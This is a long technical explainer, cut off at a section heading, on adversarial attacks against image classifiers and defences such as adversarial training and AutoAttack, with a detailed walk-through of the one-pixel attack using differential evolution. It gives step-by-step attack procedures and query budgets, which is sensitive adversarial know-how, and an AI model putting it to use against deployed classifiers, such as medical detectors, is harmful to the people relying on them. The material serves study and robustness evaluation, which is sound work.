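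The attack was usually 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, though no image took more than a few minutes. The extra time matters little to an attacker altering one picture, but it matters to anyone who wants to attack every image in a training set repeatedly.

### One perturbation for many images

All these methods start afresh for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation $v$ that an attacker could prepare in advance and add to almost any picture. They went through a set of training images one by one. Whenever $x_i + v$ still had its original label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change $\Delta v_i$ that would alter it, and updated

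$$v \leftarrow \Pi(v + \Delta v_i),$$

where $\Pi$ again brings the result back within the budget. They made several passes, until $v$ changed the labels of a large enough share of the set.

With 10,000 training images and an L∞ limit of 10 brightness steps, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. None of the validation images were used to compute the perturbations. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, an average of one for every two classes, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. Perturbations computed for one network changed between 39% and 74% of another network's labels. These percentages count all changed labels, including those of images the network had already misclassified.

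Most of the altered images received one of a handful of dominant labels, which the algorithm found by itself. The researchers guess that these classes take up large regions of the space of images. When they trained one network further on images with universal perturbations and then computed a new perturbation for it, the success rate fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

A single change that works on every image is less subtle. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that changes of this relative size, about 4%, are often slightly visible. The attacker also cannot choose which wrong label the classifier gives.

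| Attack | Size measure | Information needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | L∞, fixed budget | Gradient of the loss | 10 gradients per image at a budget of 8 |
| Projected gradient descent | Usually L∞, fixed budget | Gradient of the loss | Typically 7 to 100 gradients per start |
| DeepFool | L2, minimised | Gradients of the class scores | About 4 to 10 times a single step |
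| Jacobian saliency map | L0, kept low | Derivative of every class score for every pixel | Under a second on MNIST, impractical on ImageNet |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2, with L0 and L∞ versions, minimised | Gradients of the class scores | Up to 200,000 steps per image |
| Universal perturbation | L2 or L∞, fixed budget | Gradients of the class scores, and a set of sample images | Several passes over the set, then one addition per image |

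### Adversarial training

A model's makers can run the same attacks on their own training images. Adversarial training does this throughout training, and Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x + r, y)\Big].$$

For fixed parameters $\theta$, the attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted perturbation $r$ that gives the highest loss. The designer solves the outer minimum by choosing the parameters that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss were close to zero for every image, no permitted change to any of those images could fool the model.

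Adversarial training attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent using the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case perturbation is the right one for this adjustment. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold, because the networks aren't smooth everywhere and the attack finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments. With the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

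Mądry and colleagues also found that training on single-step attacks with a large budget does not protect a network against repeated-step attacks, so the attack used in training has to be strong. The network also has to be large, because a boundary that avoids a whole box around each image is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks could learn the task when trained on ordinary images.

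Their best CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 brightness steps, gives an idea of where the method stood in 2017:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% |
| One signed step | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy measured with any attack is an upper limit, and here it kept dropping as the attack got longer. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was still 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

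### Defences that hid the gradient

Mądry and colleagues describe a paper that reported 70% accuracy against a single signed step with a budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so that no classifier can tell which digit it showed. The 70% accuracy therefore resulted from the attack's failure, though the paper presented it as robustness.

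Defensive distillation trains one network, then trains a second network of the same size using the first network's output probabilities as labels. During training, but not in later use, it divides the class scores by a "temperature" $T$, often 100, before softmax. Early tests suggested that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS failed because the gradient rounded to zero. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. Without the division, a lead of 5 becomes a lead of 500, and softmax gives the rival class a probability of around $10^{-217}$. The 32-bit numbers that networks use can't represent anything so small, so the probability and the gradient both round to zero, and L-BFGS stopped where it started. It worked again once they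 restored the division by $T$ or gave it their own penalty. The fast gradient sign method still failed with the division restored, which they couldn't explain.

Their own attack uses the raw scores, and it succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average L2 size of the attacker's change for a random target from 0.33 to 0.60. The change was still very small, and distillation gave far less protection than its designers reported.

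Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, checked whether this was a general problem. They examined nine defences meant to withstand attackers with full access to the model, all from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or unusable, and each fault needed a different workaround.

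A defence that includes a step such as rounding removes the gradient that an attack follows. Suppose the three-pixel classifier first rounds every value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel then has no effect, so the input gradient is zero and a gradient attack never changes the image. Athalye and colleagues rounded the image as usual, but computed the gradient as though the rounding returned its input unchanged. For the image $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, this gives a gradient with signs $(-1, 1, -1)$. A signed step of 0.2 produces $(0.3, 0.7, 0.3)$, which the rounding doesn't change and the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The substitute gradient is only approximate, so the attack tends to need more steps. They call the method backward pass differentiable approximation, and it works for any layer that blocks gradients if a smooth function can imitate that layer.

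Other defences resize, crop or otherwise transform the image at random before classifying it. Because the gradient varies from one random transformation to the next, the attacker averages it over many of them at every step to find a change that works on average. A few defences pass the image through a long optimisation loop meant to remove adversarial changes. The gradient through so many repetitions vanishes or explodes, so the attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and can then leave the loop out of the gradient calculation.

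Athalye and colleagues kept to the budget set in each paper and reduced the accuracy of four defences to 0% and of two others to 5% and 9%. (Designers had combined some of these with adversarial training, but the figures are for the defence alone.) The seventh kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying idea offers no protection in theory, and that imperfections in how it worked hindered their attack. The two defences that didn't hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47%, close to the figure in its own paper. The other kept 15% against an attack with half the budget, so a defence that doesn't hide gradients isn't necessarily robust either.

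They also listed signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- A single step does better than repeated steps.
- Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring the attacker complete success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't produce more errors.

None of these five signs can appear if the gradient attack is working properly, but their absence doesn't prove that it is. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observe that treating a clean result on all five as proof had become a trend. As Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned, the signs don't cover every way of hiding a gradient. Popovic and colleagues were concerned with defences that inject random noise into the network.

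### AutoAttack

No checklist changes the fact that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to find only one that does. The person testing a new defence is usually its inventor, who chooses the attack's step size, number of steps and loss, and has little reason to keep looking for better settings after the attack fails.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings for every model and dataset, so testers don't have to choose them. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one using cross-entropy as its loss and the other using a ratio of differences between class scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100, as distillation does, leaves that ratio unchanged. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change instead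 of the highest loss. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence has hidden them.

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks. Combining attacks can lower the measured accuracy considerably, even when they are equally strong. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 5 out of ten and another succeeds on images 4 to 8, each alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but together they leave 20%. The whole test takes about as much computation as researchers were already using for their own evaluations.

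AutoAttack became the standard because it made results comparable and left nothing to tune. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under it. That accuracy is still only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks and can't be adapted to each defence. Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences by studying each one and building an attack to fit it.

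### Robust accuracy in 2026, and what it costs

Papers on robust models usually report two numbers, the accuracy on unaltered images and the accuracy under attack. They rarely say how accurate the model would have been without adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied the missing comparison in July 2026 for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. These are the results for its two best-known L∞ tests:

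| | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust model, unaltered images | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Most robust model, under AutoAttack | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Average robust model, unaltered images | 87.49% | 73.12% |
| Average robust model, under AutoAttack | 53.44% | 46.69% |
| Average loss of ordinary accuracy against a similar network | 7.59 points | 8.52 points |
| Best ordinary model | 99.50% | 91.00% |

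The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than the 20-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used. The leading model still misclassifies a quarter of the images, which are 32 pixels wide and fall into ten easily distinguished classes, when an attacker is limited to eight brightness steps. On ImageNet, where the permitted change is half as large, the leading model misclassifies 38% of the images under attack, but it gets more than half of those wrong even without an attack. The leading models on both datasets date from 2024, as do the newest entries on RobustBench.

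The loss of accuracy on unmodified images depends on which models are compared. The most robust models are 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, this means an error rate of 6.4% instead of 0.5%, or about thirteen times as many mistakes. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained network of the same design, which gives the averages of 7.59 and 8.52 points.

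That matching is rough on CIFAR-10, where more than half of the robust models had no exact counterpart with a published score, so Bunzel used a related design. With exact matches only, the average loss there is 7.92 points. These figures may understate the loss, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models had extra training data and the ImageNet baselines come from the original training recipes rather than later, better ones.

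Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, avoided the matching problem by training 229 models themselves on seven datasets. They too found that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarially trained models also made fewer mistakes under random perturbations, often fewer than models trained specifically to withstand them. The specialised methods kept more accuracy on unaltered images but were weaker against deliberate attacks.

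These L∞ scores depend on the budget in the column heading. Athalye and colleagues caution that training on L∞ examples gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Turning one black pixel white changes it by nearly 32 times the 8/255 limit, so a score of 75.28% does not measure how well the same model would resist an attacker who changes a single pixel.

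## How the one-pixel attack searches for its pixel

The one-pixel attack changes one pixel of an image to any colour so that a classifier mislabels the image. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017; journal version 2019) described the method. An earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner changed an average of 5.9 pixels per CIFAR-10 image when it aimed for the easiest wrong label to reach, but it needed gradients. The one-pixel attacker works without gradients by trying some pixels, reading the classifier's probabilities, and using the better attempts to decide what to try next.

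According to Su and colleagues, only one earlier study had considered changing a single pixel. That study picked the pixel almost at random and used the change only as the starting point for an attack that altered about 30 pixels.

### One pixel, any colour

Write $p_t(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $t$ for the image $x$. For a chosen wrong class $t$, the attacker wants to solve

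$$\max_r \; p_t(x + r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_0 \le 1, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The L0 size here is the number of changed pixels, so the attack can change all three colour values of its chosen pixel to anything in the legal range. By contrast, projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but each by at most eight brightness steps. Su and colleagues also ran the attack with three and five pixels, which only requires replacing the 1 in the constraint with 3 or 5.

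"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" explains the geometry with a grey image of three pixels. Such an image is a point inside a cube that has one axis per pixel. Changing one pixel moves the point parallel to an edge of the cube, as far as a face. The one-pixel attack searches the three straight lines that cross at the original image, and a two-pixel attack searches three planes. An L∞ budget instead allows every point in a small box around the image. The lines take up none of the cube's volume but reach its faces, while the box stays close to the original image. In a colour image each pixel has three values, so each line becomes a three-dimensional slice, and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 such slices.

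The one-pixel search can change any single color value much more than attacks that limit the overall size of the change. Su and colleagues argue that it can reach much farther from the image than those attacks, but in straight-line distance even the largest one-pixel change goes no farther than adding or subtracting 8/255 at every value.

An attacker could in principle try every option. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, and each of the three colour values has 256 settings, which gives

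$$1{,}024 \times 256^3 = 17{,}179{,}869{,}184,$$

or about 17 billion altered images. At a thousand queries a second, testing them all would take 199 days. An ImageNet picture of 227 by 227 pixels has 50 times as many options.

### Differential evolution

Gradients are poorly suited to this problem, even for an attacker who has them. A pixel's position is a whole number, so there is no gradient with respect to it, and the gradient with respect to colour describes the effect of a slight change rather than a jump from dark green to yellow. Su and colleagues instead used differential evolution, which Storn and Price (1995), in *Differential Evolution*, designed for functions that may be nonlinear and have no gradient. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by combining them with one another.

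Each candidate in the one-pixel attack is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column, its row, and its new red, green and blue values. A three-pixel candidate has fifteen. The search goes like this:

1. The attacker draws 400 candidates at random, applies each one to a fresh copy of the original image, and queries the classifier.
2. For each of the 400 places in the population, the attacker picks three candidates at random as parents and combines them into a child.
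3. The attacker applies the child to another fresh copy of the image and queries the classifier again.
4. If the child does better than the candidate that now holds the place, it takes over the place. Otherwise the attacker discards it.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, with each round producing a new generation, until a stopping rule applies.

The search draws its first columns and rows from a uniform distribution over 1 to 32. It draws its first colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review. Nearly a third of the colour values therefore fall below 0 or above 255. If the attacker clips those values to the legal range, the search starts with many fully dark and fully bright values.

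Write $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ for the three parents. Their child is

$$u' = u_1 + s\,(u_2 - u_3), \qquad s = 0.5.$$

The child is the first parent plus half the difference between the other two. In *Differential Evolution*, Storn and Price (1997) require the three parents to differ from one another and from the candidate that the child may replace.

The search takes the length of each step from the population itself, so nobody has to choose it. At the start, the candidates are spread over the whole image. Two of them are on average nearly 11 columns apart, and a typical child lands about 5 columns from its first parent. If all the survivors lie within four neighbouring columns after many generations, two parents are at most 3 columns apart, and a child can move by at most 1.5. The search thus goes from jumping across the image to making small moves around a promising spot, and the changes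 in colour shrink in the same way. Storn and Price contrast this with older evolution strategies, which draw their random steps from a distribution that the user fixes beforehand.

Standard differential evolution has one more operation, crossover, which builds the final child by taking some numbers from $u'$ and the rest from the candidate the child may replace. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) confirm in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* that the one-pixel attack leaves this out, so the child takes nothing from that candidate. (The 2017 paper confusingly calls the candidate the child's "father".) When the researchers later tried crossover in five-pixel attacks, it didn't improve the results. They suggest that a position and a colour work only as a pair, so moving a successful colour to a different pixel usually stops it from working.

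In step 4, each child competes with only one candidate. In many other evolutionary methods, the best solutions and their descendants can take over the population within a few generations, so the search covers only one region. Here a child can replace only the candidate it competes with, so a mediocre candidate on the other side of the image survives until a child competing for its place beats it. Su and colleagues expected this variety to help the search avoid poor local maxima, though they acknowledge that differential evolution doesn't guarantee finding the best pixel.

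### What counts as better, and when to stop

The fitness function decides each contest. Write $x_u$ for the original image with the candidate $u$ applied to it, and $y$ for the true class:

$$\text{targeted: maximise } p_t(x_u), \qquad \text{untargeted: minimise } p_y(x_u).$$

Targeted and untargeted searches can disagree about whether a child is better than the current candidate. Suppose the image shows a cat, the target is "dog", and the current candidate gives probabilities of 0.88 for cat and 0.06 for dog. A child that gives 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for deer and 0.04 for dog would replace the candidate in an untargeted search, because the probability of cat fell, but not in a targeted search, because the probability of dog fell too. The untargeted search doesn't favour any particular wrong class, so the probability lost by cat may end up spread over many of them.

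In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Su and colleagues attacked each image nine times, once for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any attack worked. They did not run a separate untargeted search. On ImageNet, where this approach would have taken 999 attacks per image, they minimised the probability of the true class instead. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up study, also minimised the true class's output, with the same search settings.

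The search runs for at most 100 generations. It stops earlier if the target's probability exceeds 90% in a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, or if the true class's probability drops below 5% in an untargeted attack on ImageNet. An early version of the paper used a limit of 75 generations, a threshold of 99%, and a standard deviation of 75 for the initial colours, so descriptions of the attack can differ. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, instead stops after the first generation in which the attack succeeds, which uses fewer queries but produces less confident errors.

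### A plus sign that should be a minus

Anyone who checks the formula for the child against the original paper will find a plus sign:

$$u' = u_1 + s\,(u_2 + u_3).$$

Su and colleagues printed the formula this way in both 2017 and 2018. It's almost certainly a misprint, because Storn and Price's papers have a minus sign, and in the 2018 paper Su and colleagues describe the formula as one candidate plus the scaled "difference" between two others.

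The printed version would also search very poorly. The columns in the first generation average 16.5, so a child's column would average $16.5 + 0.5 \times 33 = 33$, just outside an image that is 32 pixels wide. Its colour values would average 256, just above the maximum of 255. The search could also never settle on a good pixel. When all three parents are the same, the difference between two of them is zero, so the child is the same as its parents, but the sum would double every number.

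The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* repeats the mistaken plus sign, while *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack* (2022), which tests the attack on CAPTCHA images, has the correct minus sign. Torchattacks avoids the problem by calling a standard differential evolution routine instead of coding the formula itself.

### One update with numbers

The candidates and probabilities in this example are invented. The image is a CIFAR-10 cat and the target is "dog". The candidate that holds the place is $(20, 9, 60, 200, 140)$, a green pixel in column 20 and row 9, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.06. The attacker draws three other candidates and combines them:

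| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 14 | 18 | 230 | 40 | 90 |
| Second parent | 25 | 10 | 250 | 30 | 200 |
| Third parent | 12 | 15 | 120 | 90 | 61 |
| Half of second minus third | 6.5 | −2.5 | 65 | −30 | 69.5 |
| First parent plus that | 20.5 | 15.5 | 295 | 10 | 159.5 |
| After rounding | 21 | 16 | 295 | 10 | 160 |
| After clipping | 21 | 16 | 255 | 10 | 160 |

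An image has no column 20.5 and no red value of 295, so the attacker has to round and clip. Su and colleagues don't give a rule for either. The example rounds to the nearest whole number, rounding halves up, and then moves any value outside the legal range to the nearest limit. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) instead describes positions as fractions of the image's height and width and always rounds down.

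The child is a bright pink pixel in column 21 and row 16. The attacker paints it on the original image, without the green pixel, and queries the classifier. Suppose the classifier returns 0.60 for cat and 0.31 for dog. Since 0.31 is higher than the green pixel's 0.06, the pink pixel replaces it. The label is still "cat", so the attack hasn't succeeded yet, but the pink pixel can become a parent in the next generation.

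The parents' own probabilities don't affect whether the attacker keeps the child. Even if the first parent already gave "dog" a probability of 0.35, the attacker would still keep the child, and the first parent would stay in its own place until a better child replaced it. If the child had given "dog" only 0.05, the attacker would have discarded it and kept the existing candidate. The attacker repeats this for all 400 places in each generation. Since the children of one generation don't depend on one another, the attacker can submit all 400 images at once.

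### What the search needs and what it costs

The attacker must be able to see the classifier's output probabilities, submit thousands of altered images and change any pixel. The attacker doesn't need the parameters, the architecture, the training data or a substitute model. The classifier doesn't have to be differentiable, so the search would work unchanged on one that rounds its input, even though rounding defeats a simple gradient attack.

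The one-pixel attack is score-based because its search uses the classifier's probabilities, though *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* uses the term "semi-blackbox" because many systems reveal only a label. With labels alone, all candidates that leave the label unchanged would tie, so a pixel that lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.88 to 0.51 would rank no higher than one that has no effect.

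The same difficulty can arise with probabilities if they hardly change. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked a breast cancer detector that looks for dividing cells in 64-by-64-pixel pictures of tissue. They could reach it only through a web interface, which returned one confidence score per image. Each search used a population of 200 candidates and stopped when their scores were nearly equal. When the aim was to make normal tissue look cancerous, 99.7% of 80,725 searches stopped right after the first 200 candidates, compared with about 30% in the other direction. Lowering the threshold for stopping didn't lead to more successes, because hardly any single pixel had a noticeable effect on the scores of normal images, and the search had no better candidates to build on. The searches that continued past the first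 200 candidates averaged about 40 generations, or roughly 8,000 queries.

Su and colleagues report these averages for their own attack. The first three networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and AlexNet classifies ImageNet pictures:

| Network | Queries per adversarial image | Generations of 400 | Change per colour value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 16,000 | 40 | 123 |
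| Network in Network | 12,400 | 31 | 133 |
| VGG16 | 20,000 | 50 | 145 |
| AlexNet | 25,600 | 64 | 158 |

With 400 candidates and 100 generations, a search can use at most 40,000 queries. The paper's comparison with random search gives a figure of 80,000, which these settings can't produce. The averages are for producing an adversarial image, but a failed targeted search never reaches the 90% threshold, so it uses all 40,000 queries. An attacker who follows the CIFAR-10 procedure and tries all nine wrong classes can use more than 100,000 queries per image. Su and colleagues found targeted attacks so slow that, in a second set of CIFAR-10 experiments, they reduced the population to 300 and the limit to 50 generations, which allows at most 15,000 queries.

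They also plotted how the probability of the true class changed during successful searches, using 30 CIFAR-10 images or 15 ImageNet images per network. On average, it fell steadily with each generation. For individual images, the decline was sometimes smooth and sometimes abrupt, as one would expect when a child lands on a much more sensitive pixel. The decline was smallest for AlexNet, where the search had 50 times as many pixels to choose from but the same number of queries.

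On CIFAR-10 these searches look at only about one in a million of the 17 billion options, but that total exaggerates the difficulty, because most of the options are nearly identical colours at the same position. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* points out that allowing only the lowest and highest setting for each colour value leaves eight colours per pixel, few enough to try them all if the query limit is generous. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes $8 \times 1{,}024 = 8{,}192$ queries, fewer than any average in the table, though it would miss pixels that work only at an intermediate colour. For AlexNet, trying them all would take over 400,000 queries, so a guided search has a clear advantage there. Researchers have mostly kept to differential evolution, which was the most common choice in the 32 studies from October 2017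 to February 2026 that Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*.

The last column of the table also suggests that the attack relies largely on extreme colours. A mid-grey value of 128 can't change by more than 128 in either direction, so average changes of 123 to 158 mean that many values moved most of the way to one end of the scale. Korpihalkola and colleagues found that 2,214 of their 3,749 searches for a pixel that would hide dividing cells ended on pure yellow, with red and green at 255 and blue at 0.

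An average change of 123 per colour value corresponds to an L2 size of at least 0.84, while Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.33 for a random target. The one-pixel attack's change is small only in the number of pixels it affects. Su and colleagues describe the figures in the last column as the distortion "required" to produce adversarial images, but the fitness function depends only on probabilities, so the search did not favour subtler colours. Some of these images might have had a much less conspicuous pixel that worked as well.

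## What the one-pixel experiments found, and what later few-pixel attacks added

Su and colleagues tested the one-pixel attack on two versions of CIFAR-10. Changing one pixel altered the predicted label for about two thirds of the images in a version from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and for about three in ten in the original test set.

| | All Convolutional Network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
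|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 86.94% | 87.70% | 85.45% |
| Kaggle images, untargeted success | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, targeted success | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Kaggle images, confidence in the wrong class | 79.40% | 75.02% | 65.25% |
| Original test images, untargeted success | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original test images, targeted success | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |
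| Original test images, confidence in the wrong class | 56.57% | 60.08% | 53.58% |

All three networks are convolutional. The Kaggle experiment used 500 images per network and derived its untargeted rates from the targeted attacks. On the original test set, the researchers used 300 images for targeted attacks and another 500 for a separate untargeted search. Deriving the untargeted rates from the targeted attacks there too made little difference, giving 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%.

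Some wrong labels were much easier to reach than others. On the Kaggle images, changing one pixel often changed the label from cat to dog but hardly ever from cat to automobile. Pairs of classes that were easy to confuse in one direction were usually easy to confuse in the other. There were exceptions. In the original test set, for example, the attack often changed the label from ship to airplane but seldom from airplane to ship. For one picture of a dog, the search found, for each of the nine wrong classes, a one-pixel change that made the classifier choose that class with nearly 100% confidence.

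### Why the two versions of CIFAR-10 disagree

Kaggle's test set has 300,000 images. The original CIFAR-10 dataset has only 60,000, so at least 240,000 of Kaggle's must be copies or altered versions. Su and colleagues found rotated, clipped or blurred images, and some with a few random bad pixels, but Kaggle hasn't published how it made the changes. An image that already contains noise may be close to being misclassified before the attack starts. Su and colleagues suggest that the attack did worse on the original images because the networks classified those more accurately and confidently.

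The two experiments also selected their images differently. On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they attacked every image and treated the network's own prediction as the true label. If a network mistook a cat for a dog and changing one pixel corrected the label to "cat", the attack still counted as a success.

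Misclassified images probably explain only part of the gap. If correctly classified Kaggle images were no more vulnerable than those in the original test set, the All Convolutional Network would have had to misclassify about 60% of the Kaggle images to reach a success rate of 68.71%, even if every misclassified image was vulnerable. The rate in the table is 13%. Most of the gap must come from the images or from changes to the networks, which the researchers modified slightly and retrained for the second experiment.

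Confidence was lower on the original test set at least partly because the search in that experiment stopped as soon as the target class overtook the original one, so it didn't go on to make the error more confident. VGG16 was the hardest network to fool on the Kaggle images, but the All Convolutional Network was harder to fool than VGG16 on the original test set.

### ImageNet, extra pixels and random pixels

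On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, which classified about 57% of unaltered images correctly. Changing one of the 51,529 pixels altered the label of 16.04% of 150 test images. With so few images, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. An earlier revision of the paper reported 41.22% on 600 images from the validation set. The researchers caution that the result can depend on how the images are prepared, for example whether they are cropped or resized.

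AlexNet's average confidence in the wrong label was 22.91%. Su and colleagues conclude from this that one pixel can make its output nearly uniform across the 1,000 classes, but that doesn't follow, because a uniform output would give each class 0.1%, and the remaining 77% could be concentrated in a few classes.

On the Kaggle images, three pixels raised the untargeted success rate to 86.53% and the targeted rate to 40.57%. With five pixels, the rates were 86.34% and 44.00%. Oddly, the two extra pixels didn't help the untargeted attack, but the two experiments may have used different networks. According to the paper's text, both used the All Convolutional Network, but the results caption lists Network in Network for the five-pixel attack. A later five-pixel attack that also limited the overall strength of the change succeeded on 61% to 72% of images, depending on the network, with average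 distortions of only 14 to 23 brightness steps.

Su and colleagues also checked whether differential evolution was needed at all, by changing random pixels of the Kaggle images to random colours:

| Untargeted success on Kaggle images | All Convolutional Network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Differential evolution | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |

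How impressive the random search is depends on how many pixels it tried. The description of the procedure says 100 per image, but the discussion of the results says that both methods used 80,000. Take an image for which the random search has an even chance of success. If it makes 100 attempts, about one random change in 145 must alter the label. If it makes 80,000, the figure is about one in 115,000. The researchers conclude that pixels able to change the label are quite common in two of the three networks, which is reasonable only if the lower number is right. But in that case the comparison doesn't show that differential evolution is the better method, because it used more than a hundred times as many queries. (Why a single pixel can matter so much is a separate question, which *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* approached by tracing how the change spreads through a network's layers.)

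### The comparison with attacks that change more pixels

For the original test set, Su and colleagues compared their results with those of two other attacks, the fast gradient sign method and a local search that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had published earlier in 2017. The local search also works without gradients, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's study had used a single changed pixel as a starting point.

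| Attack | Pixels changed, out of 1,024 | Success on Network in Network | Success on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | 1 | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Local search | about 30 | 97.89% | 97.98% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1,024 | 93.67% | 90.93% |

The local search made the classifier mislabel nearly every image by changing 3% of its pixels. The fast gradient sign method changed every pixel, though each by much less. The comparison counts the pixels changed and ignores the size of each change, so it favours the one-pixel attack in measuring how much an image was altered. The one-pixel attack still succeeded about a third as often as the others.

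The success rates in the table are 35.20% and 31.40%, but Su and colleagues conclude in its caption that changing a single pixel suffices for "most of the natural images".

### Four headline figures for one paper

Surveys and later papers give at least four different success rates for the one-pixel attack. All of them come from the same preprint, which Su and colleagues revised several times:

| Version | Headline rate | How the researchers got it |
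|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 73.8% | One network |
| November 2017 | 70.97% | Average of 73.80%, 73.04% and 66.08% on three networks |
| February 2018 | 68.36% | Average of 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% |
| Later correction | 67.97% | Average of 68.71%, 71.66% and 63.53% |

In the February 2018 version of the paper, Su and colleagues described the 68.36% as a result on the "CIFAR-10 test dataset". Later versions give the same number for the *Kaggle* CIFAR-10 test dataset and add experiments on the original test set, where the rate is less than half as high. Anyone who quotes the early version will therefore overstate how often changing one pixel fools a classifier on the original test images.

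Other details are also inconsistent. The number of AlexNet images is 150 in one version and 105 in another. Neither total can produce the reported 16.04%, although 17 out of 106 would. The paper gives AlexNet's average confidence as both 22.91% and 5.53%, and the second figure comes from the earlier experiment with 600 images. The paper reports 36,000 adversarial images on CIFAR-10, but 500 images, nine target classes and five experiments make only 22,500 attempts, most of which failed. The threshold for stopping a targeted search is 50% in some versions and 90% in the last.

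The success rates on the Kaggle images have a similar problem. With 500 images, every rate must be a multiple of 0.2%, but the reported rates are 68.71%, 72.85%, 71.66% and 63.53%. The rates on the original test set do correspond to whole numbers of images, out of 500 for the untargeted attacks and 300 for the targeted ones. This is another reason to rely on the second experiment, though none of it suggests that the attack doesn't work.

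### Does one pixel fool most images?

Changing one pixel fooled the networks on only 23% to 35% of the correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, and on about 16% of the ImageNet photographs. The higher rates on the Kaggle set apply to images with unknown alterations, some of which the networks had already misclassified.

These rates are lower limits because differential evolution can miss a pixel that would have worked. Su and colleagues expected a larger population or more generations to raise the success rate. Trying the eight extreme colours at every position would find every image that the classifier gets wrong after one of those changes, but it would miss images that need a different colour.

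### Attacks with a budget of several pixels

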